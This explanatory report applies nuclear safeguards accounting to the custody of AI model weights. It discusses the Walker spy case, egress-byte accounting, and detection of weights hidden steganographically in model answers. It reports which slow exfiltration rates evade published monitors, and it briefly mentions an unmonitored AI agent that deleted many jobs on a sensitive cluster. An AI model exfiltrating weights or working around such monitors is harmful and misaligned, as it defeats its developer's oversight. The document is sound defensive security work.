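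The count can still reveal missing or unlisted copies. If a backup drive has gone missing, staff find 41 copies and the MUF is 1. If an engineer made a copy for a test and forgot about it, they find 43 and the MUF is −1. Either result needs an explanation, as it would in a nuclear store that holds only items, and an unlisted copy might be one that an insider was preparing to take out. But the count can't detect a copy that a thief sends straight out of the enclave.

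### Hashes and measurements

Staff can check each of the 42 copies by recomputing its hash, but even an exact match provides no evidence about theft.

At the plutonium fuel plant with a measurement error of 5 kg, the alarm goes off about 48% of the time if 8 kg is missing and 5% of the time if nothing is. Suppose the inspectors start out thinking there is a 1% chance that someone has taken 8 kg. If the alarm goes off, that chance rises to:

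$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.48}{0.01 \times 0.48 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 9\%$$

If it doesn't, the chance falls to about 0.5%. The test is poor, but the inspectors learn something either way. A hash of the original file will almost certainly match whether or not someone has copied the file, so a developer who saw a 1% chance of theft before the check still sees a 1% chance afterwards.

Hashes are very good at detecting substitution, such as a saboteur replacing the weights with an altered version. Nuclear inspectors worry about substitution because a diverter may leave dummy fuel assemblies in place of real ones. A thief who copies a file doesn't need a dummy, because the original is still there and its hash still matches.

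A hash is also a weak tool for finding stolen copies. If a thief changes one number out of a trillion, the model behaves almost exactly as before, but the file has a completely different hash.

### Why a gap cannot be closed by checking again

Inspectors who find broken seals in a plutonium vault can measure the canisters again, and if all the plutonium is there, they can rely on the account from that day on.

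Suppose the monitoring of the enclave fails for a week. Staff recompute all 42 hashes, and every one matches. This confirms that nobody altered or deleted the sanctioned copies, but it doesn't show whether somebody made another one, no matter how often staff repeat the check.

Continuity of knowledge is therefore the only evidence the developer can collect inside the enclave that no copy of the weights has left. Re-verification cannot replace it, whereas for nuclear material continuity of knowledge mostly avoids the need to measure again. A stolen copy might turn up elsewhere, but if none does, the thief may just be careful. The nearest nuclear equivalent is spent fuel in a closed repository, where a gap in the record is also permanent. However, with enough effort someone could dig through the several hundred metres of rock to reach the fuel, while no effort inside the enclave would reveal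 a copy outside it.

### Numbered documents and cipher keys

Armed forces have long tried to account for secrets that can be copied, and their systems look a lot like nuclear accountancy. In the United States, the strictest treatment goes to Top Secret documents and cryptographic keys (the settings a cipher machine needs to encrypt and decrypt messages).

*Keeping the Nation's Secrets* (1985), the report of a commission that reviewed security at the US Department of Defense, describes the rules for Top Secret documents at the time. Each document had a serial number. People signed receipts for it, offices recorded who had seen it, and staff took inventories. Nobody could copy it without approval from the office that wrote it, and two witnesses had to sign a certificate when it was destroyed. On a naval base or ship, a Top Secret control officer kept the account, which covered each item's source,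 movements, current custodian and eventual destruction, according to the US Navy's *Electronics Material Officer*.

The rules for keys are even stricter. The US Navy's *Electronic Key Management System (EKMS) Policy and Procedures* (2017) provides for accounting numbers, a procedure for reconciling inventories, and codes that set how strictly holders must account for each item. At every change of watch at a communications post, the incoming supervisor and a witness check all the key material, including the pages of open packages, and both sign. Under US Army rules, staff must destroy old keys immediately, with a witness and a written record. A local commander can allow up to 72 hours if the destruction equipment is unavailable outside working hours.

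A key is inventoried every shift, whereas a plutonium canister may get a physical inventory once a year. If frequent counting could protect something that can be copied, it should have protected keys.

### The Walker spy ring

In October 1967 John Walker, a US Navy warrant officer, photocopied a secret document at the Atlantic submarine headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia, and put the copy in his pocket. The next day he drove to Washington, walked into the Soviet embassy and offered to sell secrets. According to USNI News' *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2014), the material he brought included the following month's settings for the KL-47 cipher machine. He spied for almost 18 years and recruited his friend Jerry Whitworth, another Navy radioman, and later his brother and son.

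According to an official history of the National Security Agency (NSA), released in redacted form by the National Archives, the ring got its most valuable material by copying key cards for the Navy's main cipher machine, the KW-7. When a key expired, the person responsible had 72 hours to destroy it. Walker or Whitworth copied the cards before destroying them. Every few months Walker left the copies at a hiding place for a Soviet agent to collect.

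Walker's inventories presumably balanced. The Navy issued a card, the card was present at each count, and he destroyed it on time, so every entry could be true. In her master's thesis, *An Analysis of the Systemic Security Weaknesses*, Heath (2005) studied one of the systems he betrayed, which carried the Navy's orders to ships at sea. She concluded that the audits were "incapable, even in theory" of detecting illicit copying.

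Expired keys were still useful to the Soviet Union, which could record encrypted messages and read them when the keys arrived. Yet Walker said that the Navy guarded expired keys much less zealously than current ones. The Soviet Union also needed a KW-7 machine to read the messages, and North Korea had captured a working one with the US spy ship *Pueblo* in January 1968. The US services knew the machine was compromised but, according to the US Naval Institute, had always assumed that nobody could read the messages without the key lists.

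How much the Soviet Union read is uncertain. A KGB defector said it had decrypted more than a million messages, but according to the National Archives history, nobody has confirmed this. In 1994 a Russian source who said he had run the work said his team had only 25 people and a low daily output.

The accounts played no part in catching Walker. His former wife, who had known about the spying since the 1960s, told the FBI in November 1984. The agent who interviewed her thought she had been drinking and recommended no follow-up. The report sat in a file until a supervisor noticed it during a routine check about a month later, and the FBI arrested Walker in May 1985.

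In *Ultra and the Walker Case* (1997), Smith, a US Navy captain, recalls earlier signs, with Soviet ships repeatedly turning up at exactly the right time and place to watch exercises and weapons tests. Those who investigated usually blamed careless talk or predictable naval operations. Smith suggests that the NSA may have been reluctant to doubt its own systems, and that the huge cost of replacing them made it easier to believe they were secure.

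### Whether the rules or the people failed

Smith and Heath seem to disagree about what went wrong. Smith writes that the NSA's procedures for handling keys would have given adequate protection if everyone had followed them. Heath found that the system's design made it effectively impossible to detect or prevent betrayal by an insider.

Both can be largely right. The inventories could not detect copying, however well people did them, but a rule that nobody may be alone with a key can prevent it if people obey the rule. People often didn't obey it. The 1985 commission found that many parts of the Department of Defense did not follow or enforce the requirements for witnessed destruction. Walker also forged the papers showing that he had renewed his security clearance.

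Heath still has the better argument about detection. If two people break the rule together, or one signs for an absent colleague, the inventory will still balance. Whitworth and Walker were close friends who did similar work, though they did not usually serve together.

The case of Jonathan Pollard, another spy from the same period, shows how thieves adapt when documents are accounted for. Pollard, a US Navy intelligence analyst, took documents out of his office three times a week and passed them to Israel. According to the National Archives history, his handlers copied the accountable documents so that he could return the originals, but did not bother to copy the rest. Numbering the documents evidently led them to return the originals, but did not stop them from getting the information.

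Jeffrey Carney, an Air Force linguist who spied for East Germany, collected documents while on duty burning classified waste. Destruction is a weak point in any accounting system because people expect items to disappear at that stage. An operator might likewise hide a plutonium loss by claiming to have discarded more waste than it did. Deleting a copy of model weights poses the same problem, because the deletion record can be accurate even if someone made another copy a minute earlier.

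More encouragingly, the useful evidence against Pollard came from records of what he had requested, combined with a search for where it had gone. His commanding officer noticed that he had been searching computer databases for material unrelated to his job, and a colleague reported seeing him leave with classified papers. Computer records then showed that he had obtained many documents on the Middle East, and a secret search of his workspace found none of them. A count of the Navy's documents would not have singled him out, at least for those he returned.

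### What the armed forces changed

The US government set up the 1985 commission after the Walker arrests, and many of its recommendations dealt with the opportunity to copy. It proposed restricting the copying of classified papers to designated clerks, locking the copying rooms, or requiring two people to be present for each copy. In the longer term it wanted copiers that could block unauthorised use. It also recommended that nobody work alone near Top Secret material, that guards be able to search bags at entrances and exits, and that people with extensive access to keys be approved through a special programme. The department had dropped an earlier version of that programme in 1975 because it covered hundreds of thousands of people and seemed to bring little benefit.

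In 1988 the government decided to emphasize two-person control of keys more. The US Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 33-211* (1997) applied two-person integrity to all Top Secret keys, meaning that no one could have access to them alone. The Walker case also led to demands for faster adoption of electronic keying, in which equipment receives its keys electronically. Fewer people then handle a readable card, but the process creates an electronic file that someone else could steal.

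Packaging can help protect a key from being copied before it is used. The Crypto Museum describes a plastic canister for paper key tape, with two halves welded together by ultrasound so that opening it would leave visible traces. It was developed because keys were easy to copy in storage and transport, and it works very much like an IAEA seal. But it would not have stopped the copying described in the NSA history, because Walker waited until the key had expired, and by then the package had been opened legitimately.

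Replacing keys frequently limits the damage from any one copy. Most of the keys supplied in these canisters were valid for 24 hours, so a thief who copied one day's key could read only that day's messages. Walker got around this by copying many keys over many years.

Changing a key makes a stolen one useless for future messages. Weights don't have even this protection, because a stolen model keeps working after the developer releases a new one. It may lose value as better models appear, but the developer can't cancel it. Two-person rules and seals on servers are therefore easier to apply to weights than replacement is.

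### The case for counting copies

Published comparisons between nuclear verification and AI mostly concern chips, so the case for accounting for weights has to draw on related arguments. That case is stronger than the Walker story might suggest.

Weights are easier to confine than classified paper documents. The Department of Defense estimated that it classified 16 million documents in 1984, and almost four million people received classified information for their work. The weights of a leading model can stay at a few sites, which makes the secured sites proposed in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* plausible.

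People also don't need to handle weights the way Walker handled keys. A radioman had to take the key card out and put it in the machine. An AI engineer can test and run a model without having a readable copy of the file, if the developer sets up its systems that way. Software can also record every access automatically, so the record need not depend on the diligence of a watch supervisor and a witness.

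The size of a weights file also gives it some protection against theft. Walker estimated that copying 20 messages per watch, a small fraction of what he saw, would have used more than 100 rolls of film in six months, and at first everything he left for the Soviets had to fit inside a soda can. Nobody could photograph a terabyte of numbers from a screen, and a network transfer of that size is large enough to notice if someone is looking for it. However, a memory card that holds a terabyte would easily fit in the soda can, so size is a much better defence against theft over a network than against someone carrying the file out.

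A thief also needs specialised chips to run a large model at a useful speed, and chips can be accounted for like other physical goods, because removing 1,000 from a data centre leaves it with 1,000 fewer. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* applies this kind of accounting to the chips used for training. An inventory of chips could at least limit who can use a stolen model. It would do little against a state that already has plenty of chips, just as the need for a KW-7 cipher machine stopped protecting the US Navy once North Korea had captured the *Pueblo*.

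A developer can't guard copies it doesn't know about. A forgotten backup on an old server may be the easiest copy to steal, and only an inventory is likely to find it. An inventory therefore seems to measurably improve security, even though it can't detect a theft.

### The case against relying on the count

Accounting for model weights fails if it misses a single copy. Someone who wants 8 kg of plutonium from canisters that hold 2 kg each has to empty four of them, and every extra canister gives inspectors another chance to notice. Someone stealing weights needs only one copy, and can make any number of others from it.

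The number of sanctioned copies also matters more than the number of sites. Suppose each copy has a 0.1% chance per year of a monitoring gap, and the gaps are independent. With 40 copies in storage, the chance of at least one gap in a year is about 4%. If the developer instead serves the model to customers on 80,000 chips, with each group of eight holding one full copy, there are 10,000 copies and an expected 10 gaps a year. Most gaps would be harmless faults, but the developer could not show this by re-checking the files.

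Recovery is harder as well. If police find 8 kg of stolen plutonium and measurements show that it came from the vault, the vault's accounts balance again. Finding a drive that contains stolen weights does not resolve the loss in the same way, because the thief may have made other copies.

A more serious objection is that a list of sanctioned copies leaves out any unsanctioned ones. Nuclear safeguards had a similar problem. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* reports that the IAEA's earlier system, which concentrated on declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. After Iraq came close to building a weapon despite inspections, governments greatly strengthened the system, and inspectors now also use tips from national intelligence agencies to look for undeclared sites. This approach would only partly work for model weights, because an idle copy can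 be kept in a drawer, while an enrichment plant needs a building, equipment and a supply chain. The copy probably becomes detectable only when somebody runs it on a large scale or sells access to it.

A balanced account can also do harm if people take it as proof that nothing has leaked. The US Navy had detailed rules, regular inventories and a good cipher machine, and these may have made it easier to dismiss signs of Soviet foreknowledge. A developer that reports "all copies accounted for" after an intrusion could mislead itself in the same way, even if the statement is true.

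*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* raises a separate problem, that inspectors may be unable to judge what an AI system can do. A count of files would miss unrecorded copies whatever the files contained.

The case against accounting for a file that can be copied seems decisive if the purpose is to detect theft, but a developer can still use an inventory to identify which copies to guard. Evidence about theft has to come from watching those copies and the ways out of the enclave. A nuclear operator records events that change the amount of material in an area. Copying a file begins with reading it, which doesn't change the inventory, so a developer also has to record every time a person or program reads the weights.

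## Setting up a custody record for weights

A developer that wants to keep custody of its weights needs a list of the copies it has authorised and a record of how much data leaves the places that hold them. The developer can use the list to identify what to guard, but can't use it to detect a theft, because copying leaves the original in place. The record of outgoing data might reveal a theft, since a thief has to move the weights out somehow and the developer can count the bytes that cross a boundary.

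Few published sources apply nuclear accounting to weights, so most of the steps here are extrapolated from IAEA practice. The real examples come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and may not be typical of other developers.

### Drawing the enclaves

Enclaves take the place of material balance areas, and the developer first has to choose how large to make each one. The right size depends mostly on how much data has to leave. Servers that answer customers send out text all day, while a backup store hardly needs to send anything. If both are in one enclave, a 50 GB transfer from the backup store could go unnoticed among the customer traffic, but it would stand out if the backup store had its own enclave. A developer would probably want separate enclaves for training, research, serving customers and backups.

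According to *Security*, a talk on data centres published by FAR.AI, developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops, though the speaker expects them to move to data centres. A laptop makes a poor enclave because it travels and joins many networks. The simplest rule is to keep usable weights in the data centre and let staff work through an interface that returns only results. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, in February 2026 the company considered a pilot in which all work with its models, including research and training, would go through such interfaces, but it started with two other projects.

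Cloud hosts need their own enclaves because the developer doesn't control their buildings or networks. In its Risk Report of February 2026, Anthropic said it served Claude Opus 4.6, then its best model, directly and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Separate models for national security work ran in Amazon's secret and top-secret clouds, where Anthropic did not monitor usage. The most capable of these was based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model than Opus 4.6.

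Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) requires hosts to have controls equivalent to its own, including audit logging, integrity checks and approval of access. The same standard also commits Anthropic to protecting against corporate espionage teams. The forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out that this includes any such teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. A host is therefore both a custodian and a possible thief, much like a nuclear operator. The developer can either accept the host's figures for outgoing data or ask to install its own meters.

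The strictest option is to cut an enclave off from outside networks. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted this would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation reduces productivity, and planned to move some systems that run its models into isolated environments "in the near future".

### Listing the copies

Developers usually split the weights of a large model into many files, called shards, and they save a checkpoint (a snapshot of the weights) at regular intervals during training. A developer that saved a checkpoint every hour for 100 days, in 1,000 shards each, would have 2,400 checkpoints and 2.4 million files. Listing each checkpoint as one item, with an attached list of its shards and their hashes, would be more practical than listing every file as a separate item.

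The entry for each copy should give its model and version, format, size, hash, enclave and custodian, and the key that decrypts it. The developer then records four kinds of event:

- For a creation, the record names the older copy from which the new one came and the people who approved it.
- For a transfer, the sender and receiver both compute the hash. Plutonium shipments can differ by a few kilograms on arrival, but these two hashes have to be identical. Moving a file really means copying it and then deleting the original, so both copies stay on the list until someone confirms the deletion.
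- For a deletion, the record covers every place that held the copy, including backups. If the developer stored the copy only in encrypted form, destroying the key also makes any forgotten fragments useless.
- For a read, the record names the person or program and the reason.

Some of this can be automated. An Anthropic employee who needs access to weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a justification and get approval from a second person. The permission then expires automatically. This two-party rule resembles the one the US armed forces applied to cipher keys after the Walker case, but with weights, software can block access until the second person approves.

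The developer could approve a group of servers and have each one record when it loads the weights. Approving every copy by hand would be impossible for a service that runs 10,000 copies at once, because servers start and stop all the time.

Someone who can edit the list can hide a copy, so the list needs protection too. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) suggests a "model ledger" built as a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of all entries, in stages, into one final hash, so changing any entry changes the final hash. A server checks each model it loads against the ledger. Other systems keep their own records of hashes they have seen and periodically check that these are still in the ledger. An attacker would have to compromise many independent systems at once to rewrite the ledger unnoticed.

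### Deciding which derived files count

Developers make many files from a model's weights, and listing them all would make the important ones hard to find. One reasonable test for whether to list a file is whether someone who took it could get most of the model's abilities for much less than the cost of training the model. For a 1 TB model, this test might give the following results.

| File | On the list? | Reason |
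|---|---|---|
| Version compressed to half the size | Yes | Often works nearly as well, and a thief has to move only 500 GB |
| Version with extra training for one task | Yes | Contains most of what the original learned |
| Saved state of a training run | Yes | Normally includes the weights |
| One shard | As part of its checkpoint | Little use alone, but shards from different places add up |
| File of differences between two versions | Yes | Turns an old stolen copy into a new one |
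| Small add-on that adapts the model | Linked to the main model | Little use without it |
| Smaller model trained on the large one's answers | As a separate model | Depends on its own abilities |
| Saved answers to customers | No | They contain no weights, though a rival can learn from them |

The last row is the most awkward because some of a model's abilities can leave without any weights leaving. This can happen through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post that summarises the company's report, says Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and these really improve the other model at high-risk tasks. No list of copies could cover this, so preventing it is a separate problem.

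The developer also needs a rule for taking models off the list. It could stop tracking a model once it has published the weights, or once freely available models can do everything the tracked model can.

### Reconciling the list with storage

To take a physical inventory, the developer scans all the storage in each enclave and compares the results with the list. It can find four things:

- A listed copy is present and its hash matches, so no action is needed.
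- A listed copy is absent. Either someone deleted it without recording this, or a drive is missing.
- A copy is present but not on the list. The developer has to find out who made it and why, then list it or delete it.
- A listed copy is present but its hash has changed, through damage or sabotage. The developer restores it from a verified copy and investigates.

An unlisted copy of the weights may be in another format, so a search for known hashes can miss it. The scan also has to look for very large files and for data with the statistical pattern of weights. Encryption hides that pattern, so any large encrypted file without a known owner needs an explanation.

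Sampling doesn't help much. IAEA inspectors can measure 88 of 200 canisters for a 90% chance of catching someone who has to empty at least four. But a single unlisted copy matters, so *D* in the same formula is 1:

$$n = N\left(1 - 0.1^{1/1}\right) = 0.9N$$

The developer would have to scan 90% of its storage for a 90% chance of finding the copy, so it may as well scan everything. Scanning is much easier than measuring plutonium. At 1 GB per second, a computer can hash a 1 TB model in about 17 minutes, and many computers can share the work. However, a scan covers only storage that the developer knows about. Anthropic uses technical controls to stop anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside its security perimeter, which should leave fewer places to search.

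### Counterparts of seals and cameras

Between inventories, the developer needs to know whether anyone has accessed the listed copies. Encryption and hardware attestation do roughly the job of seals, and the other three measures here do the job of cameras.

- Encryption with hardware-held keys means that a chip decrypts the weights without ever revealing the key. The chip's log shows each time someone unlocked them, and an encrypted file is useless to a thief who doesn't have the key. It misses what happens afterwards, when the weights are normally in a server's memory in readable form.
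- Hardware attestation is a signed report from a chip on the software that a server has started. It shows that the server was running approved software, and the developer can withhold the key from any server that fails. It misses flaws in the approved software and misuse by people with permission to use it.
- Access logs show who read which copy, and when. They miss any activity outside the logging system, and they don't show why an authorised person read the file. Anthropic discovered one unmonitored AI agent on a sensitive cluster only because it had deleted a large number of jobs.
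- Network sensors show how much data left and where it went. They miss drives that someone carries out, and they can't see inside encrypted traffic.
- Video of server halls shows people opening cabinets or removing drives. It misses copying over a network, and possibly a memory card small enough to hide in a hand.

The IAEA's rule about independence applies here too. If one administrator can switch off both the access log and the network sensor, the developer effectively has only one measure.

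Unlike a seal, encryption also prevents unauthorized access, so it is useful even if nobody reads the log. Confidential computing extends this protection by keeping data encrypted in memory as well. In February 2026, Anthropic's candidate projects included a study of whether it could use confidential computing throughout a model's development.

### Balancing the bytes

The simplest way to use a model's size to protect it from theft is to limit how fast data can leave. At 10 gigabits per second, transferring 1 TB takes about 13 minutes. At 10 megabits per second, it takes more than nine days, which gives the developer time to notice.

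Anthropic introduced "preliminary" limits of this kind, which it calls egress bandwidth controls, in May 2025. It has not said publicly what the limits were. It expected to lower them over time until stealing weights undetected became very difficult, even for an attacker who had already broken into much of its network. Anthropic says it also had to find out how data was leaving its systems, and that this improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks.

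A limit stops fast theft but not slow theft. For that, the developer needs an account of outgoing data. It sends all traffic from an enclave through a few gateways, counts the bytes, and subtracts those it can explain:

$$\text{unexplained egress} = \text{total egress} - \text{explained egress}$$

An explanation has to come from a record that the sending computer can't change. A transfer to another enclave counts as explained if the other enclave confirms that it received a file with the right hash. An answer to a customer counts if it belongs to a logged request. A day's account for an enclave that serves customers might look like this:

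| Data leaving in one day | GB |
|---|---|
| Total at the gateways | 1,450 |
| Less: copy of a model sent to a listed cloud host | 1,000 |
| Less: answers that belong to logged requests | 400 |
| Less: logs and backups confirmed on arrival | 45 |
| Unexplained | 5 |

The developer adds up the unexplained amounts and compares the total with the size of the weights, the equivalent of a significant quantity in nuclear safeguards. At 5 GB a day, a full 1 TB copy could leave in 200 days and the compressed 500 GB version in 100, so it makes sense to base the comparison on the smallest version that still works well.

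The account needs a separate line for drives. If staff send 20 faulty 8 TB drives for disposal in a month, those drives could carry out up to 160 TB of data, far more than the unexplained network traffic. The developer can count a drive as zero TB if staff destroy it on site in front of a witness, or if it holds only encrypted data and the key is safe.

### Checking the text that customers receive

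An attacker who controls a server could hide pieces of the weights in the 400 GB of answers in the table, using steganography, a technique for concealing data in ordinary-looking text. Those answers would still count as explained in the account because they belong to real requests.

To see how much they could carry, suppose a service produces 100 billion tokens a day. A token is a word or part of a word. If the model chooses each one from a list of about 131,000, a token can carry at most 17 bits:

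$$\frac{100 \times 10^9 \times 17}{8} \approx 212 \times 10^9\ \text{bytes, or 212 GB a day}$$

At that rate, an attacker could extract 1 TB in 4.7 days. This is a worst case, because text carrying 17 bits per token would be gibberish that a simple filter would catch. But filters miss slower attacks that keep the text natural.

Rinberg and colleagues propose checking the answers by running the model again. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token and picks one at random, using a number called a seed. With the same request and seed, it should pick the same tokens. The developer logs every request, answer and seed, and a separate, trusted server recalculates a random sample of the answers. Checking an answer takes less computing time than producing it, because the server can check all the tokens at once instead of generating them one by one.

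The two runs don't always agree, because computer chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how they divide up the work. In these experiments, rounding could have changed about 2% of tokens. The trusted server therefore estimates how likely an honest run would have been to produce each token. It classifies likely tokens as safe, unlikely tokens among the model's top few choices as suspicious, and any other unlikely token as dangerous. If the cutoff is the top eight choices, a suspicious token can carry at most 3 bits.

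Rinberg and colleagues tested this on answers to 500 real user prompts, using several open models. For one with 30 billion parameters, an attacker who wanted to avoid detection could use less than 0.5% of the original capacity. In the example, that leaves about 1.06 GB a day, so sending 1 TB would take about 940 days instead of 4.7. The other 5 GB a day of unexplained traffic would then be the larger problem. Using both, an attacker could send 6.06 GB a day, or 1 TB in 165 days.

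Random sampling works much better for messages than for storage, because a thief has to use many messages to move a terabyte. If 1% of messages contain hidden data, checking about 460 at random gives a 99% chance of including at least one, however many messages the service sends. For the same chance of including at least 100, the sample has to be about 12,460.

The result assumes that the checking server is honest and doesn't leak the weights itself, that the logs are complete, and that the attacker can't influence the seeds or predict which answers the server will check. The method doesn't cover physical theft or other ways of getting the weights out of the data centre. Many commercial services speed up their models by having a smaller model draft the text. The experiments didn't include this technique, which could leave more room for hidden data.

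### Too many false alarms

False alarms are a more immediate difficulty. In their abstract, Rinberg and colleagues say that fewer than 1% of honest tokens raise a flag, but in their list of contributions they put the rate at 0.01%. If the service checked all 100 billion tokens, the first rate would mean up to a billion flags a day and the second about 10 million. Both are too many to investigate one by one, so the developer needs a way to combine weak evidence from many answers. The 2025 paper deliberately left this problem open.

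In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) first tried raising the alarm at the first dangerous token. In tests on series of 250 answers from four models, the alarm went off for at least 98% of the honest series. It also missed every attack by someone who didn't know the seed, because that attacker's tokens were suspicious but never dangerous.

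Their alternative keeps a running score that starts at 1. Suppose that 5% of honest answers contain a mismatch too large for rounding to explain easily. Each answer with such a mismatch might multiply the score by 10.5, and each answer without one would halve it. On honest traffic the average multiplier is:

$$0.05 \times 10.5 + 0.95 \times 0.5 = 1$$

The score therefore tends to grow only if large mismatches become more common than they should be. The alarm goes off when the score reaches 200. The chance that honest traffic ever pushes it that high is at most 1 in 200, or 0.5%, however long monitoring lasts. The full method averages seven such scores, each for a different size of mismatch, and allows another 0.5% for errors in estimating the honest rate. The overall chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, provided honest traffic stays similar to the sample used to set up the test.

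This method detected every series from the attacker who didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers. An attacker who knew the seed was harder to catch. The method always detected the faster of these attacks on two of the models, but missed nearly all of them on the other two, whose honest answers varied more. One attack that it always missed carried about 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, the attacker in the example would extract 380 MB a day and take just over seven years to extract 1 TB.

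A developer could probably do better with more data. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues set the honest rate from only 125 answers per model. Even if a kind of mismatch never appeared in those answers, the method has to allow for a true rate of up to 5.6%, and an attacker who stays below that rate can escape detection. With 12,500 answers and still no mismatch of that kind, the limit falls to about 0.06%.

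Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues note that even a slow leak is enough to reveal a small secret. At 0.03 bits per token, a typical 256-bit encryption key would take fewer than 9,000 tokens to leak. This is a strong reason to keep the keys for the weights in hardware that never reveals them. Otherwise, an attacker who already had an encrypted copy of the weights could obtain the key through a few long answers from the model.

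### Slow theft and the running total

In the IAEA's terms, bandwidth limits are aimed at abrupt diversion and the running total at protracted diversion.

The total should cover all the enclaves that hold the same model, since a thief could take a tenth of the weights from each of ten places. It should also carry over from one reporting period to the next. It can restart when the developer replaces the model with one trained from scratch, because pieces of the old model don't help to complete the new one. If the developer does this every 180 days, a leak of 1.06 GB a day yields only about 19% of a 1 TB model. If the new version is mostly the old one with some extra training, the total should continue.

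Rinberg and colleagues similarly argue that if a leak takes months or years, the model may no longer be valuable by the time the thief has it. Plutonium stays useful in a weapon for much longer, so the IAEA cannot rely on delay. A developer can rely on it only while its models improve quickly and the old ones are not dangerous in themselves.

Unexplained egress is also harder to interpret than material unaccounted for (MUF). MUF can be negative, so honest measurement errors partly cancel out over the years, but unexplained egress is almost never negative, so it accumulates. A developer that fails to explain 5 GB a day will reach 1 TB in 200 days even if nobody has stolen anything. Once the total reaches the size of the weights, the developer can no longer use the account to rule out that a copy has left, but the total doesn't show that one has. The developer can reduce the total by tracing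 and explaining old traffic, as long as the records still exist.

### How far the published controls go

In a 2024 RAND study, Nevo and colleagues defined five security levels that many later discussions use. According to Rinberg and colleagues, a level 1 system can probably stop amateurs, level 3 can stop criminal groups and insiders, and level 5 might stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Rinberg and colleagues present their own method as a step from level 3 to level 4.

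RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the approach to the research ideas behind models, describing 44 methods of attack and another five security levels. A custody record would be of little use there, because nobody can list all the copies of an idea.

Anthropic's 2025 standard included more than 100 new controls. It was meant to stop most attackers, but not states that target the company specifically or "sophisticated insiders". The company defines these insiders as people who have, or can request, access to systems that process weights. John Walker would have met this definition, and the Navy's inventories failed against insiders like him.

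The August 2026 report lists ten main controls on weights, including egress limits, two-party approval, storage restrictions and central monitoring. Anthropic removed caveats about six of them from the public version, so outsiders can't judge how complete those controls are. Sophisticated insiders and states with new methods of attack were still out of scope, and Anthropic said no leading developer could yet stop them. It expects the problem to get harder as it adds data centres with uneven security. Better defences against distillation may also make stealing the weights more attractive by comparison.

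In October 2026 Anthropic reported building a prototype that runs on its live service and checks that answers come from a specific set of weights. Its stated purpose is to reveal whether an attacker has altered or replaced a model, but the 2025 proposal uses the same kind of check to limit theft. As part of this work, Anthropic began signing all the tokens that pass between its internal systems, much as IAEA cameras sign their images. The signatures have so far caught one harmless error.

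The same update added goals for the physical security of data centres, which matter more as Anthropic builds its own. The company also aims to have central records of all its critical AI development by 1 January 2027, and to use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff, intruders or AI systems.

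## Judging a gap in the custody of weights

A custody gap is a period or place for which the developer's record can't show what happened to the weights. For example, a log may have stopped for 40 minutes, a server may have failed its attestation check, a drive may be missing, or outgoing data may be unexplained. The developer has to work out how much data could have left, decide what it can conclude from that, and look for a copy elsewhere, because rechecking the files can't close the gap. Few published sources describe how to do this, so the grades and most of the worked examples here extend IAEA practice by analogy.

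### How much could have left

The most data that can leave through a network link during a gap is the link's capacity multiplied by the length of the gap. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing text, points out that this limit holds whatever method the attacker uses.

Suppose an enclave's logs stop for 40 minutes, or 2,400 seconds, and its only link carries 10 gigabits per second:

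$$\frac{10 \times 10^9 \times 2{,}400}{8} = 3 \times 10^{12}\ \text{bytes, or 3 TB}$$

In a 40-minute gap, a link running at 10 gigabits per second can carry 3 TB. That is enough for three copies of a 1 TB model, so the developer can't rule out a theft. If the link is capped at 100 megabits per second, at most 30 GB could have left, which is 3% of the model, so a full copy can't have gone out through that link during that gap.

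The same cap would let 1 TB out in a little over 22 hours, so it helps only if someone notices the gap within a day. A thief could also get the whole model by using 34 gaps of 40 minutes each, so the developer should add 30 GB to its running total of unexplained egress after each one.

Compression makes the 30 GB limit less reassuring. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a thief could shrink weights by a factor of 16 to 100 and later restore most of the model's ability with some extra training. Those factors apply to models stored at two bytes per parameter. A model with 1 trillion parameters takes up 1 TB at one byte each but 2 TB at two, so it would shrink to between 20 GB and 125 GB. A 20 GB copy could have been sent out during the 40-minute gap, so the developer can rule out the theft of a full-size copy but not of the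 most compressed one. To rule out both, it would need a bandwidth cap below about 67 megabits per second.

The higher compression figures are less certain. In Brown and colleagues' tests, a model with 1.5 billion parameters lost less than two percentage points on a general knowledge test at roughly 16-fold compression. One with 7 billion parameters lost more at milder compression, though it also got much less retraining. Brown and colleagues found signs that bigger models compress better but did not fully test this. A developer should probably still assume the smaller compressed size, because wrongly ruling out a theft is likely to do more harm than an unnecessary investigation.

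The calculation also depends on a cap that the attacker can't change. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposal named after the highest of RAND's five security levels, calls for hardware-enforced limits, which hold even if nobody detects the attack. It assumes that the model is much larger than the data that legitimately has to leave. A busy service may send out so much text that a low cap would interfere with customers' use. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests compressing the answers, since text generally compresses better than weights. In the strictest version, the most capable model sends only a few bits to a weaker model, which writes out the full answer.

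Other gaps need slightly different calculations:

- After a failed attestation, the gap starts at the last successful check, because the server may have been running the wrong software ever since. The calculation has to include every link the server could reach.
- For a missing drive, the limit is the drive's capacity, however short the gap. An unencrypted 8 TB drive could hold eight usable copies.
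- For unexplained egress, the limit is the measured amount, provided the attacker couldn't alter the meter.

A second, independent record can greatly lower the limit. If the access log failed but the byte counter at the gateway kept working and recorded 12 GB, then at most 12 GB left through that gateway, even on the fast link. Network records don't cover someone who carries the weights out on a memory card, so the developer also needs video or search records for the same 40 minutes.

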